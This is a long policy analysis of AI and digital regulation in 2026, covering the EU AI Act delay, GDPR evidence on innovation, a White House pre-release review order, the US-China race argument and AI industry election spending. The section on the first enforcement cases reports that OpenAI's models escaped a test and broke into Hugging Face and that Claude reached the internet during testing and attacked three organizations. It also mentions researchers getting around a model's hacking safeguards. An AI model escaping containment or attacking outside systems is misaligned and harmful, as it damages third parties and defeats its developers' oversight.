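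The postponement could also let more systems avoid the duties altogether. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their providers later make significant changes to the design. The regulation confirms that a company can keep selling new copies of such a system without meeting the duties. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could escape them for as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Frequent software updates limit the exemption, but the exemption still gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and change little afterward.

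Legislators also tightened some rules. They banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without consent, and gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose developer also makes the underlying model. According to Cooley, they refused to abolish the public register entry for companies that declare their own systems low-risk, but they simplified it.

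*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission said the whole package, including its data rules, would save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That is less than 0.03% of one year's EU output, and under 1% of the extra investment that Draghi wanted every year. The figure covers only administrative costs, so it leaves out any products that companies would have abandoned because of the rules. Those losses could be much larger, and economists have tried to measure them for an earlier European law.

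### Apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and it gives people rights to see and delete their data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Like the AI Act, the GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans. Its effects are the closest available evidence of what the AI Act might do.

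*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most striking figures. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of total use, so most people would hardly have missed them. The fall in new apps matters more because developers rarely know in advance which app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. The economists calculated from this that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. They did not put a value on the added privacy.

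Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), blamed Google for most of the disappearances. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it carried out its first large purge of outdated apps. Apple, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, roughly as many as before. Europe also supplied less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to remove a third of the world's apps.

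The study has no comparison group that could settle this, because Janßen and colleagues looked for developers unaffected by the GDPR and found none. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did 38% to 50% of apps from India, Japan and four other distant markets. These similar rates could mean that the GDPR changed the app business everywhere or that something else did.

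But Google's purge doesn't explain everything. The number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, although in 2017 Apple had tightened its own rules against apps built from templates. Apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that did not. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. These answers are good evidence that the GDPR stopped some products, but they suggest a much smaller effect than the loss of a third of all apps, though the survey missed developers who had already given up.

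### Venture capital after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) had a better design. It compared the change in investment in EU startups with the change in the United States and elsewhere over the same months. A worldwide boom or slump would affect both groups, so the difference between the two changes should show the effect of GDPR.

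A later version of their analysis, described in a press release on PR Newswire, estimated that the number of monthly EU deals fell by 26.1% and the average amount per deal by 33.8%. AdExchanger, citing the version in *Marketing Science*, reported a 36% relative drop. That version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, added that new companies, companies that rely on data and companies that sell to consumers suffered most. The GDPR should affect these companies most, which makes it more likely that the law caused the drop.

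The method can overstate Europe's loss when investment moves to the comparison group. If the GDPR leads an investor to put $10 million into a startup in Boston instead of Berlin, Europe loses $10 million and the comparison group gains $10 million, so the measured difference is $20 million. Europe's loss is real, but innovation worldwide may not have changed.

The study also covered only about a year after the law took effect, when nobody knew how strictly regulators would enforce it. Investors may have waited and then returned. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), cannot show whether investors came back, because its data ended in 2019.

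Even if the fall were permanent, it would explain less than half of Europe's lag. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts annual venture capital over the past decade at 0.2% of output in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. The drops in the number and size of deals would together mean that the GDPR had cut the EU total by about half, so undoing them would raise the EU's share to roughly 0.4%. This is an upper limit, since the decade includes years before the GDPR, but the lost investment would still be a very expensive side effect for a privacy law.

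### French firms with 49 employees

The economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used French labor law as a cleaner test in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). A French company takes on many extra duties when it reaches 50 employees, such as setting up a committee to represent its workers. Larger companies are generally more likely to patent inventions, but the share that did so dropped just below that threshold. When demand grew in their export markets, most companies patented more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because growth would bring the extra duties.

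The economists estimated that the rules reduce innovation in France by about 5.7%. Most of the loss was in small improvements, since a company with a major invention will grow past 50 employees anyway. The evidence for the dip is strong, but the 5.7% figure depends on their economic model. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in software.

The result concerns labor rules, but any law that gets stricter at a fixed company size could have a similar effect. The AI Act already gave lighter treatment to companies with fewer than 250 employees, and the Omnibus extended much of it to companies with fewer than 750. This relieves many growing companies, but growth still becomes expensive at the higher threshold.

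### The opposite hypothesis

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that strict rules can make companies more innovative. They wrote that pollution is often wasted material, and that a company that must reduce it may discover a cheaper process it had overlooked. In a study they cited, only one of 181 waste-prevention measures at chemical plants had raised costs overall.

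Economists replied in the same journal issue that a collection of successes can't show what happens on average. Later research mostly supports a weaker claim, that environmental rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology. Evidence is mixed on whether these inventions usually cover the cost of the rules.

Some AI rules could plausibly benefit the companies they regulate. Mandatory bias testing may reveal that a hiring tool rejects good applicants, and the employer gains from fixing it. A developer that must secure its models may also avoid an expensive theft. But testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons seldom improves the product. The reason to require it is to prevent harm to other people, whether or not the company benefits.

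Porter and van der Linde also said that rules encourage innovation only when regulators set goals without dictating methods, allow time to adapt and keep uncertainty low. The EU failed to keep uncertainty low when it scheduled duties without the standards that explained them and then changed the dates a few days before the duties were due to apply. Companies lost nothing by waiting, and those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

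### Estimates for the AI Act itself

The AI Act's high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody has been able to measure how complying with them affects innovation, and the figures in the debate are forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes technology rules, predicted that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had helped to produce the cost figures behind that prediction, objected that it misused them. Their estimate of up to 17% in added costs applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only to companies that weren't already taking any of the required precautions. If a tenth of systems are high-risk, adding 17% to their costs raises total AI spending by 1.7%.

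The figure could still be 17% for an individual company, such as a startup whose only product is a hiring tool, even if the average is lower. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they are lighter, and the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. A study of that year would provide little evidence of what happens under enforcement.

### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

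The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasts two accounts of why Europe has so few large technology companies. Vice President JD Vance blamed its regulations in a speech in Paris. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, thinks this mistakes the cause. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, names four others:

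- **Capital markets.** European companies depend heavily on bank loans, and banks seldom lend to a startup with no profits and nothing to offer as security.
- **Fragmentation.** A startup that expands from Lyon to Milan meets a different language, tax system and company law.
- **Bankruptcy law.** Many European countries have made it slow and shameful for failed founders to clear their debts and start again.
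- **Talent.** The United States has attracted more of the world's engineers and founders, including many Europeans.

Both timing and comparisons within Europe support her argument. Amazon and Google started in the 1990s and Facebook in 2004, long before the GDPR, so Europe had already fallen behind when the law arrived. The GDPR applies equally in Sweden and Italy, but Sweden attracts several times as much venture capital for the size of its economy, so the law cannot explain the difference between them.

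The timing is less decisive than it looks, because the EU adopted its first general data protection law in 1995 and rules on electronic privacy in 2002, well before the GDPR. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011) that banner ads became much less effective in Europe after the 2002 rules, compared with ads elsewhere. Google and Facebook made their money from advertising, so a European rival would have had a harder start even before 2018.

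Bradford's four causes are also not fully separate from regulation. If the GDPR drove away investors, as Jia and colleagues found, then weak capital markets are partly a result of it. Bradford's argument is also about why Europe fell behind, while legislators have to judge what another rule would do now. Even if regulation explains little of the gap, a new rule could still widen it.

Still, if Bradford is mostly right, a further two-year pause would do little to produce a European OpenAI while founders struggle to raise money and expand across borders. Fixing some of these problems would also require new European laws, such as one creating a single form of company valid in every member country. The evidence as a whole supports the view that digital rules have real costs, which fall mainly on young companies and those that depend on data, but that they are probably not the main reason for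 Europe's lag. This is a narrower claim than either side usually makes. The evidence has almost no bearing on duties that apply only to the largest AI developers.

### Personal data for AI training

The other half of the Digital Omnibus would loosen the GDPR, and it is not yet law. On October 21, 2026, national governments agreed on their position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new article that would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest". A company relying on this basis doesn't need people's consent, but it has to weigh its own interest against theirs.

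Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the change would mainly give them legal certainty. That certainty is useful because a developer that trains on data unlawfully may not be able to remove the data from the model afterward. Supporters of the change have not shown that current law has stopped anyone from training a model, but developers would benefit even if it hasn't.

Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner whose lawsuits overturned two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States, calls the proposal a "land grab". The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes him saying that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game". His group, noyb, described the governments' position as "digital expropriation". That description overstates the rule, which still requires a balancing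 test, but most people won't know that a company has used their data, so they can't object.

Business groups were unhappy for the opposite reason. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the governments had rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have freed many companies from the GDPR altogether. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had moved in entirely the wrong direction.

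Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

### The first cases against frontier developers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine a model, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

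OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first developers to face these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers.

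*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the two incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But it also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the models began attacking real companies.

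If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act has a serious gap, because the models caused harm before they were on sale. If it does not, developers will have to meet European safety duties inside their laboratories, many of which are in California. They could then reasonably complain that Europe is regulating research, which the Act was supposed to leave alone.

A fine would not delay any model's release. Tighter containment might slow testing a little, although both companies had their own reasons to want it after the break-ins. An order to withdraw a model from Europe would deprive Europeans of any benefits the model provided. The argument against delay would have much force against the Act's duties for frontier developers only if regulators issued such an order.

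## The White House order on testing models before release

The Trump administration warned Europe against AI rules more than a year before it considered reviewing frontier models itself. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off", according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. He also said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025).

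Although Vance was making the race argument, he granted that safety concerns do not all "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). But he never said how much regulation would be too much. In 2026 the White House drafted an order with a limit in days, so the delay can be compared with the size of the American lead.

### Mythos and the May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company refused to release it publicly. Instead it gave access to the US government and to a small group of technology companies and banks, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

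The administration had no settled way to handle such a model. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to run the testing. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the FDA's drug approval, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, without any written rule for doing so.

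Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text of the draft order. Under the draft, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have used classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then have chosen to give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Much of the rest directed agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

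In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) called the draft "about as mild an intervention" as a serious response to the risk could be. Several developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, examine their models before release.

### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 at a ceremony with technology executives. The White House called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he thought the order "gets in the way", adding, "we're leading China, we're leading everybody".

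David Sacks, who had left as AI czar in March, had raised objections with Trump shortly before. According to a Politico report that Gizmodo summarizes, he argued that the companies were already cooperating and that any federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge. He also feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory.

The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced AI, had also helped to persuade Trump by phone. According to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk denied this, and Meta said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the cancellation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* places all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but doesn't establish whether Musk and Zuckerberg called before or after the decision. A source also told Axios that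 Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored the voluntary review. They and Google had the most advanced American models, so the order would have delayed their releases more than those of Meta or Musk's xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI's support is some evidence that they did not expect the delay to ruin them.

Sacks's objections also conflict with each other. On his podcast that month, he said government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because developers were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. If so, a review while the models were being withheld would have delayed their release very little. A long delay was likely only for a developer that would otherwise have released a dangerous model immediately, which is when a review is most useful.

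Many Republicans disagreed with Sacks. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to require testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters favored government testing before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the figure may be somewhat high.

### What changed in June

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to a news report that the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reproduces. The main change cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the review voluntary when others wanted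 it mandatory.

The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks feared such a requirement and had pushed for language of this kind, but the May draft, which Trump cancelled, already contained the same clause word for word.

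Sacks could fairly reply that the clause offers little protection, because a later president can replace an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI. But Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress. The clause therefore ruled out something the order could not have done anyway.

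News reports mostly described the 30 days as a wait before public release. The order places them before release to trusted partners and sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage may last. The public could therefore wait well over a month, although developers remain free to refuse to take part.

OpenAI called the order an important step, while Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer, who had asked Congress in 2024 to block AI licensing, had the opposite objection and criticized the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute supported the order overall but worried that the government could "weaponize" the NSA's discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that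 allows voluntary federal vetting*).

### Compulsion by another route

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department banned foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down Fable 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do the same things. It restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days.

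At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches much the same conclusion.

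Events therefore partly confirmed Sacks's fear. However, the Commerce Department acted under export-control law, which existed long before the order, so it could have done the same without the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the government would act case by case and in a hurry. The order did not prevent this, because agencies had not finished its voluntary framework when the department acted.

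The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, put its findings in writing and send them to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. These limits would make government action more predictable for developers, but only a binding law could guarantee them, so a company that fears arbitrary restrictions may have a reason to want more legislation.

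The administration finished the framework in August, but according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unpublished in mid-October. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, which a developer keeps on its own computers, and does not clearly define which abilities or risks bring a model under review.

### Three assumptions

The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examined the race argument on its own terms. He asked whether giving up safety rules would bring the national security that its supporters promise. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

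1. **The lead lasts.** A period of faster development has to produce an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. **Rules slow progress substantially.** If they don't, removing them gains little. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, a confusing name because it says that the drag from rules is high.
3. **The net effect is safer.** The security that comes from being first has to exceed the new dangers of developing and releasing AI with little oversight.

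Abiri thinks all three are weak. The argument needs all of them, so a serious failure in any one would defeat it. But the answers can differ from rule to rule, because a ten-year halt and a 30-day review have very different effects on a lead of a few months.

### How long the lead lasts

Moriarty reported in June 2026 that Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months. Sacks wants light regulation and gave the figure as a warning, so it isn't a neutral measurement, but it can still be used to test his argument.

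Abiri relies on older measurements from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. He concludes that leads in AI disappear within months.

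If Sacks is roughly right, Chinese developers were still at least half a year behind 16 months after the Arena scores nearly met. Scores on one test can converge because both countries' models are near the top of its scale, while the leader moves on to harder tasks. Each American advance may spread quickly, but the United States can stay ahead by continuing to make new ones. Abiri's evidence is therefore strong against the idea that a single burst of speed would secure a permanent lead, but weaker against the idea that America can stay somewhat ahead for years.

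Computing power is one reason it might. Abiri cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity. American companies also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. He notes that Chinese developers nearly caught up anyway by using their chips more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, although its total development cost was probably far higher. More computing power still helps a country run more copies of a model, which becomes more valuable as AI does more of the work.

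If the American lead depends on computing power, export policy may affect it more than testing does. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chips, which are much better than those it could previously sell in China. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. But anyone who thinks a month of voluntary testing endangers the American lead should also worry that these chips could help China close it.

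Chinese developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation shortens the lead, as Abiri's argument requires. But it also means that a delay gives up less of the lead, because a review that postpones public release by a month also postpones this copying. Rivals cannot collect answers from a model that only a small group can use.

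### How much a review slows developers

Sacks's figure makes it possible to express each delay as a share of the lead, counting a month as 30 days:

| Delay | Length | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review period that some companies reportedly wanted | 14 days | 8% | 5% |
| Review period in the June order | 30 days | 17% | 11% |
| Review period in the May draft | 90 days | 50% | 33% |
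| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 days | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6's wait for clearance | 12 days | 7% | 4% |

A 90-day wait would have been long compared with the lead Sacks described, so he had good reason to ask for a shorter one. But it is much harder to argue that the 30-day review would have made America lose the race.

Even these shares overstate the loss, because they are calculated as if delaying a model's release delayed AI development by the same amount. A company can work on its next model while the government examines the current one. If every American release came a month late, the public would always have models a month older than it could have had, but the delay would not add up from one model to the next. The government would have each model during its review, so its security agencies would not fall behind.

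The delay does cost a company revenue from the public, which helps pay for its next model. Foreign customers may also turn to Chinese products if Washington can cut them off without warning. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), written for the risk-analysis firm RANE, warned that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese companies sell competing models. This is a stronger objection to the sudden suspension of Fable 5 than to a review of known length.

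The length of a review also depends on who does it. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a warning from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, that developers had recently released six models in three months. With 90-day reviews, the government might have had to examine all six at once. The Atlantic Council says the Commerce Department's testing office is short of money and has no confirmed director.

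Abiri draws a comparison with medicine, where the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the agency deadlines and let it charge fees. This shows that more staff and firm deadlines can shorten a review without abolishing it, though drug trials still take years, so regulation can still be a heavy burden. Studies of European privacy law found larger costs for young companies, but the White House review applies only to the most advanced models.

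### China's own rules

The race argument usually assumes that Chinese developers face no similar delays. In January 2025 Sacks wrote that Biden's AI order had restrained American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not". Biden's order had required some developers to report their safety tests. When Sacks wrote this, China had required security assessments of public AI services for more than a year.

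China's rules of July 2023 require companies to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and produce content that reflects "core socialist values". Abiri cites the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that Baidu waited roughly six months for approval to release its chatbot Ernie Bot. The wait was about six times the maximum review period in Trump's order, and Baidu had no right to refuse the review. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes government vetting of American models, says that Beijing holds "veto power" over which AI products its citizens can use.

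But part of the comparison favors Sacks. China's final rules were much lighter than the first draft, which would have required a license for every service. They apply to services for the public, so a company can train a model and use it in its own research without waiting for approval. Approvals became faster once companies knew which documents to submit, and most leading models then cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri also cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage.

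The Chinese assessments also deal mainly with political and other unlawful content. They are a real burden on developers, but they don't show that China tests its models for the hacking ability that led to Trump's order. China's example therefore shows that a country can review models before release and still compete at the frontier, but not that a review for dangerous abilities would be no more burdensome, or that China would agree to one.

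### Whether going faster makes a country safer

Mythos is a good test of Abiri's third assumption because its ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. An American lead in this ability is useful for defense only if Americans fix their own systems before rivals can attack them. By Sacks's estimate, they have six to nine months. Giving banks, hospitals and utilities early access is a good use of that time.

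Public release, however, can end the American lead in a dangerous ability even while China remains months behind in development. A Chinese intelligence agency doesn't need to build a model like Mythos if it can use the American one through a false account. In such a case, delaying the release protects the lead.

This protection is limited because no American review can stop people from using a similar model if a Chinese developer later publishes one for anyone to download. The framework excludes open models anyway. A review can therefore provide time to prepare, but a 30-day wait would have little benefit if nobody fixed any software during it.

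Abiri also considers biological weapons and AI that people cannot control. In both cases, an American company could cause a disaster at home while the country was winning the race. But he argues mainly against removing safeguards in general, and some safeguards will do little good. Someone could accept that racing is dangerous and still oppose a particular test because they doubt it would detect the danger.

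### When a short lead could be decisive

The race argument is strongest when applied to AI that speeds up AI research. Models already write much of the code at the leading companies. If they also come to do most of the research, a country that is six months ahead will be the first to use them for it, and its lead in capability could grow quickly.

Suppose an American company builds a model that doubles the speed of its research, and a Chinese company builds a comparable one six months later. In those six months the American company makes a year's progress at the old speed, while the Chinese company makes half a year's. The Chinese company is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap between their models' abilities has doubled. If each new model speeds up research further, the gap keeps growing. A small lead could then become a large military advantage before the other side could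 catch up.

Abiri accepts part of this. He writes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His first example is securing critical infrastructure, which was also the purpose of the White House review.

Whether the review would weaken this kind of lead depends on who may use the model during the 30 days. If only customers have to wait, research suffers little, because the company's scientists can keep working with the model. But Axios reports that the August framework would limit employees' access during the review. If that limit covers the developer's researchers, Sacks's argument is much stronger.

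If a model doubles the speed of research, a company that can't use it for 30 days loses 15 days of progress at the new speed. If this happened with four models a year, each doubling the speed again, the company would lose 60 days a year, and a six-month lead would be gone in three years. These assumptions are extreme, and officials reduced the problem by asking companies to submit models close to release, after researchers have had time to use them. Still, the calculation suggests a simple improvement, which is to let the developer's researchers keep using the model under strict security while the government tests it.

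The strong version of the argument also increases the need for care. A model that can rapidly improve its successors could cause harm inside the company before release. It would also be the most valuable model to steal, and a rival that copied it could erase the lead at once. Vance himself warned in Paris that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their militaries. Anyone who believes six months could decide the contest should want developers to guard their models tightly, even if that slows them slightly.

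### Doubts about the race itself

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than Abiri, arguing that American claims about a race with China to superintelligence overstate the evidence and make cooperation on safety harder. China can invest heavily in factories, robots and widely used software without staking everything on building superintelligence first.

Xi Jinping said in 2018 that China should "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. These statements show that China is competing, but not that it is racing toward the same goal. Xi also warned in 2025 of "unprecedented risks and challenges", which suggests that some discussion of safety may be possible. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's aims, believing in a race can create one, because each government has less reason to accept limits when it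 expects the other to ignore them.

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, is more concerned with who benefits from the argument. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls it a cover for companies "to concentrate even more power and funding". The institute says companies present themselves as "too strategically important to fail", much as large banks were too big to fail in 2008. Companies do use the argument this way, as OpenAI did when it asked for access to copyrighted works, but they also use it selectively. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause would give power to America's adversaries, yet his company supported the draft order in 2026.

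The events of 2026 also show that making this claim is risky for companies. Once officials accepted that frontier models were vital to national security, they had a reason to control them. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Then the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off Fable 5, reportedly giving it as little as 90 minutes to comply. That was far harsher than the voluntary review that Sacks had persuaded Trump to put off.

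## Industry money in the 2026 US elections

AI investors and companies put money into the 2026 elections to influence Congress. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) names three more backers: the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

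In August 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins 2026) described Leading the Future as a $140 million network. Other news reports that summer said it had raised just over $75 million, so the larger figure may include pledges.

The group's stated mission is to fight policies that hold back innovation, keep AI's benefits from reaching people or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". This combines the race argument with a form of the cost-of-delay argument. The group also wants a single national standard for AI. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt warned of groups that want to "open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence", according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Supporters of AI rules could be wrong about the effect on China without wanting China to win.

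The founders of Leading the Future copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the group, had advised Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to defeat critics and help allies in both parties. One of those critics, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat, and Congress later passed a law the industry wanted. Such a campaign works mainly by making other politicians afraid to oppose the industry.

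### AI money on both sides

AI industry money went to both sides of the 2026 campaign over AI regulation. Public First, the main rival network, supports stronger safeguards and opposes federal attempts to block state laws without setting adequate national rules. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic gave $40 million in all.

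*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money for public education lets the nonprofit spend other donors' money on campaigns. Between April and June, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* also reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

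People from OpenAI backed opposing super PACs. Brockman and his wife funded Leading the Future, while some current and former OpenAI employees supported Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives set up to oppose it. John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also supported Guardrails Alliance. Meta and Google concentrated on state races, where Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on candidates friendly to AI.

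The two main networks also disagree less about policy than their advertising budgets suggest. Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future supports New York's RAISE Act in its final, weaker form. Carson said that if Congress produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order".

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act and entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The group spent about $8 million against him. Super PACs that favor AI rules spent more than $18 million supporting him, most of it from Public First.

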